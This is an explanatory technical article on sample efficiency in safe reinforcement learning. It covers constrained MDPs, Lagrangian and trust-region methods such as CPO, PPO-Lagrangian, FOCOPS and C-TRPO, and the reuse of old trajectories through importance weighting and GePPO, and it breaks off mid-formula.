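# Sample efficiency in safe reinforcement learning: reusing past trajectories under cost constraints

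## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what does sample efficiency mean in it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. The harm might be a collision, a damaged object or a robot moving faster than it should.

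Most successes of reinforcement learning have come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that some agents would have to train in the real world, because human behaviour and other very complex systems are hard to simulate. A real-world mistake does as much damage during training as it does afterwards, so the amount of experience an agent needs affects safety as well as expense.

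### A robot, a goal and some hazards

In a simple example, a small robot has to reach a goal on a flat floor. Between the robot and the goal are several circles, called hazards, which it should stay out of. At every time step, the robot's sensors supply a state s, which consists of its speed and the distance and direction of the goal and the hazards. The robot then takes an action a, which is how hard to turn and how hard to drive forward. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, written π. It is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability in each state.

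Running the policy for a full episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Each step also yields a reward r and a cost c. The reward is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less than immediate ones. At γ = 0.99, a hazard contact 100 steps away weighs about 0.37 as much as a contact now. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward the policy will collect on average from state s onwards. Its close relative Q(s, a) is the same average when the first action is a and the policy takes over after that. The difference between them,

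A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

is the advantage: how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in that state. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the same three quantities for cost. If a hazard sits on the straight line to the goal, driving straight ahead has a high reward advantage and also a high cost advantage, which is bad. A detour gives up a little of the first to lower the second.

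### The constrained problem

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a cumulative cost that must stay below a limit:

maximise J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses before training.

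A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every hazard contact. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against it. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that gives a safe policy at the end of training does not constrain the policies before it. VentureBeat (2019) quoted OpenAI's description of the alternative, which is to choose an acceptable collision rate first and adjust the collision penalty until the agent meets it. Someone must still write a cost function that captures the harm in question, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints only move that difficulty elsewhere. They reply that cost functions could also be learned from human data, and that a rule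 such as "do not strike a person" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can go well over the limit. For example, a policy satisfies a limit of 25 if nine episodes have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 160, because the average is exactly 25. Stricter constraints cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, cap the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, or set a separate limit in every state. The benchmark results below all use the average over all episodes.

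### The multiplier

The usual way to solve a CMDP turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. It combines the two objectives into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, in units of reward. Training alternates between two updates. The first holds λ still and changes the policy to increase L, so that the agent seeks reward minus λ times cost. The second holds the policy still and moves λ to decrease L, which comes to

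λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's current cost is 40 per episode and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.15, and hazards become more expensive at the next policy update. If the cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.10 and the agent can take more risks for reward. Methods of this kind go by the name "primal-dual", the policy being the primal variable and λ the dual one.

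The scheme is easy to add to almost any learning algorithm, but it has a known weakness. For a fixed policy, the value of λ that minimises L is zero when the cost is under the limit and infinite when it is over. The method's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the step size, as Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, λ adjusts late and the cost swings around the limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Safety-Gymnasium* when they compared PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at each update. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit.

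The second update also needs a value for J_c(π), which the algorithm has to estimate from data. If the estimate is wrong, the Lagrange multiplier will be wrong too, so the source of the data matters a good deal.

### Fresh data and old data

An on-policy method updates a policy only with data collected by that policy or its immediate predecessor. It runs the robot for a batch of episodes, makes an update and discards the batch, because the rewards and costs were measured under the old policy. An off-policy method updates a policy with data collected by other policies, usually its own earlier versions, which it stores and reuses many times. The behaviour policy, which collected the data, can therefore differ from the target policy, which the method is improving. Off-policy methods generally need far fewer steps in the environment, but most safe methods are on-policy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement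 Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) attributes this to the ability of on-policy updates to enforce the limit directly on the policy that produced the data.

### Two budgets

In ordinary reinforcement learning, sample efficiency means reaching a given reward in few environment steps. Liu and colleagues define it for the safe setting as reaching the same reward with both the fewest interaction samples and the lowest constraint violation cost. The two are linked because the total cost incurred in training is the number of steps times the average cost per step.

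If two methods incur the same cost per step, the one that needs a tenth of the steps does a tenth of the harm, which is why Liu and colleagues say that worse sample efficiency usually means more violations. But the cost per step can differ between methods. For example, an on-policy run of 10 million steps at a cost of 0.025 per step would have a total cost of 250,000, while an off-policy run of 1 million steps at 0.1 per step would total 100,000. The off-policy run would use 10 times fewer steps but reduce harm only 2.5-fold. At 0.3 per step, its total would be 300,000, more than that of the longer run.

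Liu and colleagues plotted reward against cumulative cost for their off-policy method and several on-policy ones on five robot tasks. Their method reached the same reward as the on-policy ones with 100 to 1,000 times less cumulative cost. However, they had shortened the episodes and, in the goal tasks, kept the floor layout fixed. These changes make learning easier for every method, so the ratio may not hold on other tasks.

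Methods trained for the same number of steps can also differ widely in how many safety violations they commit while learning. Li and colleagues trained four off-policy methods for 512,000 steps each on a simulated road intersection without traffic lights, and counted how often the car crashed or left the road during training. The count ranged from 739 for CAL to 3,589 for a variant of ORAC, which explores more. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold gap.

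### Training cost and test cost

Training cost is the cost incurred while collecting data, and test cost is the cost of the learned policy during evaluation. The two can differ widely. In 2,000 test episodes at the same intersection, the ORAC variant had 18 collisions and CAL had 23, so the ORAC variant did slightly better in the test despite a far worse record in training. Testing only the finished policies would not have revealed the difference in training, which would have mattered most if the cars had been real.

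For an on-policy method the two costs are the same, because the policy being evaluated also gathers the data. An off-policy method often collects data with a different policy, one that adds randomness or deliberately favours untried actions. That policy can exceed the limit even when the target policy stays within it. Li and colleagues argue that d should apply to both costs, and say that on-policy methods meet this requirement naturally. One constraint does cover both costs in on-policy methods, but individual runs can still exceed the limit, as results further down show.

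To measure training cost, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which meets the limit if it is at most d. For example, a rate of 0.025 with 1,000-step episodes gives an average cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can hide a dangerous start to a long run, and that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

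Their own experiments show why both measures are needed. Across 18 environments, the final policies of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6 per cent of the excess for plain PPO, which ignores cost. But PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate over all of training was still about a quarter of PPO's. Its final policies also earned only 24 per cent of PPO's reward.

### Converting an episode limit into a discounted one

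People set limits per episode, such as 25 hazard contacts in 1,000 steps. Off-policy methods mostly learn a cost critic Q_c, a function that predicts future discounted cost, and 25 is the wrong number to compare its output with. Liu and colleagues convert the limit by assuming that a violation is equally likely at every step. Each of the T steps in an episode then carries an expected cost of d/T, and adding these up with discounting gives

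d_discounted = d × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, γ^T is almost zero and the denominator is 10, so the discounted limit is about 2.5. In the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues, which have a limit of 10, episodes of 400 steps and γ = 0.975, the discounted limit is about 1.

The assumption matters because the discounted sum depends on when the contacts happen. If all 25 fall in the first 25 steps, their discounted sum from the start of the episode is about 22, nine times the converted limit. If they all fall in the last 25, the sum is close to zero, though the episode's cost is still exactly 25. Li and colleagues state the problem using an average of the critic's predictions over all the states a policy visits, which changes the size of this distortion but doesn't remove it. An off-policy method can therefore satisfy its discounted constraint and still exceed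 the episode limit, even with a perfect critic.

### The benchmark tasks

Much of the evidence on safe reinforcement learning comes from two families of simulated tasks. The first is navigation, which began with Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, and continues in its successor Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues. A robot (a simple Point, a two-wheeled Car or a four-legged Doggo, among others) must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. In Safety Gym the layout changes randomly every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. By default, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, and most steps give no cost signal.

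The second family is locomotion with a speed limit. A simulated body such as a hopper, an ant or a humanoid earns reward for moving fast and staying upright, and incurs cost when it exceeds the limit. Reward and cost conflict constantly near the limit, whereas in navigation they conflict only around obstacles. Li and colleagues found such a conflict in fewer than 10 per cent of cases during the first 200,000 steps of navigation training.

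Ji and colleagues ran both families with a cost limit of 25. The table shows four of their tasks, with costs converted from multiples of the limit to cost per episode.

| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Reward of PPO-Lagrangian, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 48 | 38 | 47% |
| Car robot, buttons | 402 | 12 | 1% |
| Ant, speed limit | 958 | 6 | 54% |
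| Hopper, speed limit | 550 | 22 | 58% |

On the speed tasks, the multiplier removes nearly all the excess cost but reduces the reward by a little under half. On the harder navigation tasks, the Point robot stays over the cost limit even though the method is on-policy, and the Car robot stays within it by making almost no useful progress.

Tasks with the same name also differ between papers. Ji and colleagues describe the cost in the speed tasks as the body's speed, while Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed threshold (2.62 for the ant, 0.74 for the hopper) and 0 below it. The first signal gives a cost critic far more information than the second. Li and colleagues also lengthen the navigation time step to 2.5 times the original, following earlier off-policy work, and they give the limit for the speed tasks as 5 in their main text and 25 in their appendix. Counts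 of steps or violations can be compared between papers only where these settings agree.

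## Why do on-policy safe methods discard their data?

After each update, a safe method must estimate the cost of a policy that has not yet collected any data. Estimating this cost from another policy's trajectories is difficult, and the estimate gets worse as the two policies differ more. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, which addresses this difficulty by making small updates and collecting a new batch after each one.

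### One iteration of CPO

Each iteration of CPO starts by running the current policy, π_k, for a batch of steps. Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps in their experiments. For their humanoid robot, a batch was 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. CPO computes the average discounted cost J_c(π_k) from the batch. It also uses two learned value functions to estimate the reward advantage and the cost advantage of every action in the batch.

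CPO then looks for a better policy π. It cannot measure J_c(π) without running π, so it uses a prediction called the surrogate:

J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here s is a state that π_k visited, a is an action that π would choose there, and A_c is the cost advantage under π_k. Suppose γ is 0.99, the discounted limit is 2.5 and π_k has a cost of 2.0. If π's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.004, the predicted cost is 2.4 and π is acceptable. At 0.006 the predicted cost is 2.6, which is over the limit. The batch contains only actions that π_k chose, so the calculation multiplies each action's cost advantage by the importance weight π(a|s)/π_k(a|s), which is 2 for an action that π would choose twice as often as π_k.

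The formula would be exact if the states also came from the new policy. A robot that steers slightly further left at every step may, after 50 steps, reach a part of the floor it never visited under π_k. The importance weights correct for the change in steering, but the batch has no information about hazards in the new area.

For this reason, CPO searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_k is at most δ. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the policy picks a steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, δ = 0.01 lets the centre of the curve move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations.

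CPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large neural network, so CPO approximates reward and cost linearly and the KL divergence quadratically. Because of these approximations, a step can exceed the cost limit, so a line search shortens it until the estimates from the batch satisfy both the cost limit and the trust region. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO updates the policy only to reduce cost.

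CPO then discards the batch and runs the new policy. The next batch provides the first direct measurement of how the update changed the cost, and CPO also uses it to compute the following update. CPO evaluates candidate policies with the surrogate, so it doesn't have to run each one. Without the surrogate, checking the constraint after each policy update would require additional samples, as Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) point out in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*.

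### How much does the guarantee promise?

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far the cost can exceed d after an exact CPO update:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.014. Dividing by 0.0001 gives a possible excess of about 140.

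In the earlier example, an episode limit of 25 became a discounted limit of about 2.5, so the bound allows 57 times the limit. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which is less than the bound allows. With these numbers, the guarantee rules out nothing, even when the data are completely fresh.

The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case for how a change in behaviour affects which states the robot reaches. At γ = 0.99, discounting gives the robot an effective horizon of about 100 steps. A small change in each action can build up over those steps until the robot is in a very different state, and the extra cost there can build up over another 100 steps. Each effect contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound.

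The formula still shows how step size affects the error. The surrogate matches the true cost and its slope at π_k, so its error shrinks faster than the step does. The penalty in the bound also vanishes as δ approaches zero. However, with ε held at 0.1, reducing the penalty to 0.25, a tenth of the discounted limit, would require a δ of about 0.00000003. In practice ε would shrink too, because a policy close to π_k has an average cost advantage close to zero, but the permitted steps would still be tiny. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with the full theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, and CPO uses the larger trust region instead.

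The same formula applies to older batches. Suppose the data came from a policy ten updates ago, and each update moved the policy by the full amount in the same direction. The old and current policies would be about ten times as far apart, and the penalty would also be about ten times as large, at about 1,400. Cost predictions based on a batch therefore become less reliable with each update.

In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, CPO did far better than the bound guarantees. On their two simplest tasks, both with a point robot, the cost followed the limit almost exactly. For most tasks they added a safety margin: a network predicted the risk that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO constrained the sum of this risk and the real cost. The margin made up for almost all of the approximation error, though CPO came close to meeting the limit without it.

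CPO did worse on Safety Gym, where layouts change. Averaged over Ray and colleagues' 18 environments, its final policies still incurred 59 per cent of plain PPO's excess cost, whereas PPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of it. But CPO earned 78 per cent of PPO's reward, more than three times as much as PPO-Lagrangian.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) attributes CPO's violations to noisy estimates of cost advantage and to a constraint that has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Fresh data remove the mismatch between policies, but a batch can still be too small, or contain too few events that incur a cost, to give an accurate estimate.

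### A multiplier that follows measured cost

PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need to predict the new policy's cost. It runs the current policy, averages the total cost per episode, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ by comparing that average with the cost limit d. PPO then updates the policy using the combined advantage A − λA_c.

The measured average is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost, so errors in individual batches average out over many batches. The algorithm can add up the cost of each complete episode and compare the average directly with the limit of 25, without converting that limit to a discounted one. The measurement also includes any cost caused by the policy's random exploration, because the policy under constraint is the one that collected the data.

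An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If a batch has 20 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average is about 4.5, so a policy with a true cost of 25 will often have an estimated cost of 21 or 29. Averaging over the last ten batches would reduce this noise, but it would bias the estimate whenever the policy is changing. If the cost had risen steadily from 15 to 40 over those ten batches, their average would be 27.5, far below the latest policy's cost of 40. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, λ would then rise by 0.025 instead of the 0.15 that the latest policy's cost would give.

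Even the fresh measurement is one update late, because it describes the policy before the change. Achiam and colleagues saw this effect when they compared CPO with a multiplier method that used the same trust region. When they trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle, the multiplier method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at about iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. At 100,000 steps per batch, this was about 35 million steps into training, so a long record of acceptable cost did not ensure that a new behaviour would meet the limit. In the point-robot tasks, starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

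This comparison favours CPO, whereas the Safety Gym results favour multipliers. Ray and colleagues also tested a multiplier with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the reward-only method that CPO extends. Its excess cost was 1.8 per cent of PPO's, so small trust-region steps alone cannot explain CPO's 59 per cent. The multiplier probably does better because λ accumulates past violations, so the pressure to reduce cost keeps growing while measured cost stays above the limit. CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so an error in its estimate of how actions affect cost directly affects the result.

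### PPO already reuses each batch

An on-policy method can use a batch more than once before discarding it. PPO shuffles the batch, divides it into small groups called mini-batches and makes one gradient update with each. It then reshuffles the batch and repeats the process, and each complete pass is called an epoch. A batch of 2,048 steps in mini-batches of 64 gives 32 updates per epoch, or 320 in ten epochs.

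After the first update, the policy is no longer exactly the one that collected the data. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes on-policy and off-policy learning as a spectrum. PPO is conventionally called on-policy because it discards the batch at the end of the iteration.

PPO keeps the mismatch small by clipping the importance weight. If w is the weight of an action and A its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

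min(wA, clip(w, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)A),

where the clip function replaces any w outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common value of κ is 0.2. Suppose an action has a positive advantage. At first w is 1, and each update makes the action more likely. Once w passes 1.2, making the action still more likely no longer increases the objective, so this sample stops contributing to the gradient. For an action with a negative advantage, the same happens once w drops below 0.8. As the epochs go on, more samples reach this point and the batch has less left to teach.

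Clipping removes the incentive to push a sample's weight further out of range, but the weight can still move. All actions share one network, so an update for one sample also changes the probabilities of others, and a clipped sample has no gradient to pull its own weight back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports weights above 4 in practice, far outside the intended range. It also reports that, in a million samples from its benchmark tasks, the condition under which an update pushes an out-of-range weight further out held in 25 to 45 per cent of cases.

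The clipped objective therefore sets no formal trust region, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that the policy can move irreversibly and arbitrarily far beyond the clipping range. But if the weights all stayed between 0.5 and 2, they would still amount to an effective trust region, according to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022). Some implementations add a direct check. The PPO version that Ray and colleagues used, for example, relies on early stopping, which ends the passes over a batch before the planned number of epochs.

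In the safe setting, the drift also means that a policy that met the cost limit at the start of the ten epochs may exceed it by the end, and the algorithm can't detect this until the next batch. PPO-Lagrangian in its usual form changes λ once per batch, so hundreds of policy updates can follow a single measurement of cost. The estimated cost advantages also still describe the policy from before the first update. More epochs would extract more from the same data but also lengthen the time without a measurement. Keeping batches from earlier iterations would add data from older policies, and importance weights would have to correct for much larger differences.

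### FOCOPS, CUP and C-TRPO

Later on-policy methods kept the fresh batch and changed what happens to it. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Zhang and colleagues, first uses the measured cost to update the multiplier. It then works out what the ideal new policy would look like if no neural network had to represent it:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ)

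The temperature τ controls how strongly the policy responds to advantages. With τ = 1.5 and λ = 1, an action with a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.9 has an exponent of −0.2. Its probability falls by about 18 per cent before FOCOPS rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

FOCOPS then makes several passes over the batch to move the network towards this ideal policy. It leaves out any state where the KL divergence from π_k exceeds δ, and stops when the average divergence exceeds δ. This makes it clearer when to stop reusing the batch than clipping does. FOCOPS earned the highest reward of four methods on five of six locomotion tasks with a speed limit, and its average final cost was never more than about 3 per cent over the limit on any of the six. CPO stayed within the limit on all six, unlike on Safety Gym. Zhang and colleagues listed the use of off-policy data as future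 work.

Constrained Update Projection (CUP) takes its general approach from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). The earlier method first takes a trust-region step towards higher reward, ignoring cost, and then moves to the closest policy that meets the cost limit. CUP also uses projection, but its gradient updates avoid the compute-heavy second-order calculations. Both methods must make two decisions from the same batch, one about reward and one about cost.

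Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), by Milosevic and colleagues, changes the shape of the trust region by adding a term to the KL divergence. This term grows increasingly steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit and is treated as infinite beyond it. Near the limit, a step that raises cost therefore uses up the divergence allowed per update faster than one that leaves cost unchanged. If the measured cost still exceeds the limit, C-TRPO uses its batches only to reduce cost. In the experiments, it resumed improving reward only when the cost had fallen to 80 per cent of the limit.

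Milosevic and colleagues compared ten methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 10 million steps with five random seeds. C-TRPO's final policies were within the cost limit on average, unlike those of CPO and CUP, and earned competitive rewards. C-TRPO also accumulated notably less excess cost during training than the other high-reward methods, including FOCOPS and CUP. P3O, which uses a fixed penalty weight, accumulated even less excess cost than C-TRPO but earned less reward. C-TRPO's performance depended closely on accurate cost estimates, so even with a better trust region, it still needs informative data.

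### What the discarded data contained

Collecting fresh batches takes many interactions with the environment. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving research, reports that earlier code for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian needs tens of millions. Most of those are ordinary steps that the next batch easily replaces, but data on an accident is harder to replace because the agent has to have another accident to collect it.

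If a serious collision happens once in 100,000 steps on average and each batch has 50,000 steps, about 61 per cent of batches will contain no collision. In those batches, only what the cost value function retains from earlier training marks the dangerous action as costly. If collisions are the only source of cost, the measured average cost in those batches is zero and λ falls. When a collision does happen, the algorithm uses that trajectory for one update, or for a few epochs in PPO, and then deletes it.

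The policy network, the value functions and λ carry over between iterations, so the agent keeps some of what it learned from the trajectory. But later updates can overwrite this, and the algorithm cannot go back to the trajectory to relearn it. Over 10 million steps, the agent would have about 100 such collisions, but about nine in ten updates would have at most one to learn from.

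## Can importance weighting make old trajectories usable?

An agent could keep its old batches, including the rare ones with a collision, but their costs come from policies it no longer follows. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving an old trajectory more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it, and less weight if it is less likely. The corrected estimates are exact on average, but on long episodes they vary too much to be useful. Practical methods therefore correct only for the choice of action and keep the new policy close to the old ones.

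### Weighting whole trajectories

Let μ be the behaviour policy and π the target policy. The probability of a trajectory under π starts with the probability of its first state. Each step then multiplies it by the probability that π takes the recorded action and the probability that the environment moves to the recorded next state. Under μ, only the action probabilities are different. Dividing one total by the other cancels everything to do with the environment and leaves the importance weight of the trajectory:

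w(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × …

The agent can calculate the importance weight without knowing how the robot or the hazards move, as long as it has stored the probability that the old policy μ gave to each action.

Averaging the trajectories' costs, each multiplied by its weight, gives an unbiased estimate of J_c(π). Suppose the old policy drove through a hazard in 80 of 100 episodes, at a cost of 10 each, and took a detour at no cost in the other 20. The new policy drives through the hazard only 40 per cent of the time, so the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the hazard and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the detour. The weighted average is (80 × 0.5 × 10 + 20 × 3 × 0) / 100 = 4, which is the new policy's true cost. This works only if the old policy μ sometimes takes every action that the new policy π might take. If the old policy never turned left, reweighting its trajectories can't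 give an estimate of the cost of turning left.

### How small changes multiply

The average weight is always 1, but the weights can be so uneven that a few trajectories determine the estimate. The effective sample size is the number of fresh trajectories that would give an equally accurate estimate. For N weighted trajectories, it is about N / E[w²], where E[w²] is the average squared weight.

Suppose the old policy draws a steering angle from a normal distribution of fixed width, and π shifts the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation in every state. For one step, E[w²] is e^0.01, or about 1.01, so the effective sample size barely falls. But the weights multiply across steps, and over 1,000 steps E[w²] is e^10, or about 22,000. The effective sample size of N trajectories is then about N/22,000, which is about 0.002 episodes for a batch of 50.

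This is a smaller change than a typical CPO update. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.005, half the limit for a trust region of δ = 0.01. If the policy used the whole trust region, E[w²] would be e^20, or nearly 500 million. Trajectory weights therefore fail even on the batch from the previous iteration.

They also tend to fail dangerously, by underestimating cost. In the example with a tenth of a standard deviation, the median weight is about 0.007, and about one trajectory in every 1,300 accounts for half of the total weight. A batch of 50 episodes will probably contain none of those trajectories, so the estimated cost will usually be far too low, and a Lagrangian method would reduce λ when it shouldn't.

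One improvement is to weight the cost at step t only by the actions up to step t, since later actions cannot affect it. E[w²] is then only 2.7 at step 100. But by step 1,000 it is 22,000 again, and late hazard contacts count as much toward an episode limit as early ones.

### Weighting single steps

The alternative is to use only one factor of the product, π(a|s)/μ(a|s), and use the advantage A_c(s, a) to account for what happens afterwards. CPO's surrogate does this with fresh data. With older data, E[w²] stays at 1.01 in the steering example, so 50,000 old steps are equivalent to about 49,500 new ones.

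As in CPO, the drawback is that the states still come from μ, so the data contain nothing about states that only the new policy reaches.

An exact correction would multiply each sample by the ratio of how often the current policy visits that state and takes that action to how often the old policy does. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling*, used this ratio in their theory but note that it is usually hard to compute because the visiting frequencies have no closed-form formula. They studied the natural policy gradient, a relative of TRPO that accounts for how strongly each network parameter affects the policy, and reused data from the previous K − 1 iterations.

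Even when every importance weight is correct, reusing old trajectories to evaluate a new policy can give a biased estimate, because the same data helped to choose that policy. For example, a batch may by luck contain few collisions near a particular corner. The update then makes the robot cut that corner more often, and evaluating the new policy on the same batch underestimates how often it will collide there.

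Lin and colleagues proved that this bias becomes negligible as training continues, that the algorithm converges, and that reuse improves the asymptotic convergence rate by an order of 1/K. The proof assumes independent samples. To get each one, the agent has to restart the environment, run for a random number of steps (about 100 on average at γ = 0.99) and keep only the last step. In their experiments on classical benchmarks, reuse also helped with ordinary trajectories. However, the problem they analysed has no cost limit, and the bias can still matter early in training, when the policy changes quickly.

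### Rare costs

Rare costs increase the variance further because the estimate depends on only a handful of samples. Suppose an old policy cuts a corner and hits a pillar in 1 step in 1,000, while the new policy does so in 1 in 100. Each hit has a cost of 1 and an importance weight of 10. On average, 1,000 old steps contain one hit, which gives the correct estimate. But there is a 37 per cent chance that they contain none, which gives an estimate of zero, and two hits give double the true value. A sample of 1,000 steps from the new policy would contain about ten hits, so about 100 of these fresh steps would give the same precision as the 1,000 old ones.

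The usual effective sample size does not show this. Here E[w²] is 1.08, which suggests that the 1,000 old steps are worth 925 fresh ones. That estimate is roughly right for a quantity that varies at every step, such as forward speed, but nine times too high for the cost.

If the new policy is more careful than the old one, the effect reverses. Suppose the new policy hits the pillar in only 1 step in 10,000. The 1,000 old steps still contain one hit on average, with a weight of 0.1, while 1,000 fresh steps would usually contain none. The old data therefore estimate the new policy's hit rate about as precisely as 10,000 fresh steps would. Stored accidents are most useful for checking that a more cautious policy has reduced a known danger, and least useful for checking a bolder policy.

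With trajectory weights, the two sources of variance multiply. In the steering example, if one episode in 100 has a collision and collisions are unrelated to the weights, it would take about 2.2 million episodes just to bring the standard error of the estimated collision rate down to the true rate.

### Combining data from several policies

Old batches contain data from many policies. The simplest way to combine them is to weight each sample using the policy that collected it and average over all the batches. A sample can then have a huge weight if the policy that collected it rarely took that action, even if another of the policies took it often.

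The balance heuristic avoids very large weights by dividing the target policy's probability for an action by the average probability over all the policies in the store. Suppose the store holds the target policy, which takes an action with probability 0.5, and an older policy, which takes it with probability 0.01. If the action comes from the older batch, its ordinary weight is 50. Under the balance heuristic it is 0.5 / 0.255, or about 1.96. As long as the target policy is in the store, the weight cannot exceed the number of stored policies, which here is two. Both methods are unbiased when the samples are independent of the target policy, and the balance heuristic has close to the lowest variance possible for a scheme of this kind. It takes more computation, because every stored sample needs a probability under every stored policy.

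### GePPO

PPO can learn from several recent batches at once by weighting individual steps. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) proved a guarantee for reward that holds with data from the last M policies. It has the same form as the on-policy bound, but the penalty depends on the average distance between the new policy and the M old ones. They used this guarantee to derive GePPO, a modified version of PPO.

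First, GePPO recalculates the advantages of old samples for the current policy. Second, it moves the clipping range. If an action has become twice as likely since an older policy collected it, its weight starts at 2, and PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would exclude it if its advantage were positive. GePPO centres the range on 2, so that clipping limits only further changes to the policy. Third, it takes smaller steps. To keep the same worst-case loss as PPO while using the last four batches equally, it must divide the clipping width κ by 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.08. It also lowers the learning rate whenever the policy changes by more than the target amount.

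GePPO makes up for the smaller steps by updating more often. If PPO needs B small batches for one reliable update, GePPO can update after each small batch. According to Queeney and colleagues, this increases the total distance the policy can move during training by a factor of 2B/(B + 1), with the same number of samples used for each update. The factor is 1.33 for B = 2 and always less than 2, so the theoretical gain is modest.

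On six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, GePPO needed 15 to 77 per cent fewer steps, depending on the robot, to reach the reward that PPO had after a million steps. The smallest saving was on the humanoid, the most complex of the six. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022), a follow-up, extended the approach to other on-policy algorithms, but its guarantee still covers only data from recent policies.

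### How many old batches help PPO?

GePPO changes several parts of PPO at once, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from the old data. Montenegro and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, keeping PPO's clipping and tuned settings but training on data from the ω most recent iterations, including the current one. One variant, ωPPO-U, computes each sample's importance weight relative to the policy that collected it. The other, ωPPO-BH, uses the balance heuristic.

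Both variants keep each sample's original advantage estimate, which describes the old policy and comes from the value network of that time. Recalculating it would take more computation. But the stale estimates add a penalty to the guarantee, and for ωPPO-U it is

[4R_max(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)] × (average distance between the current policy and those in the window),

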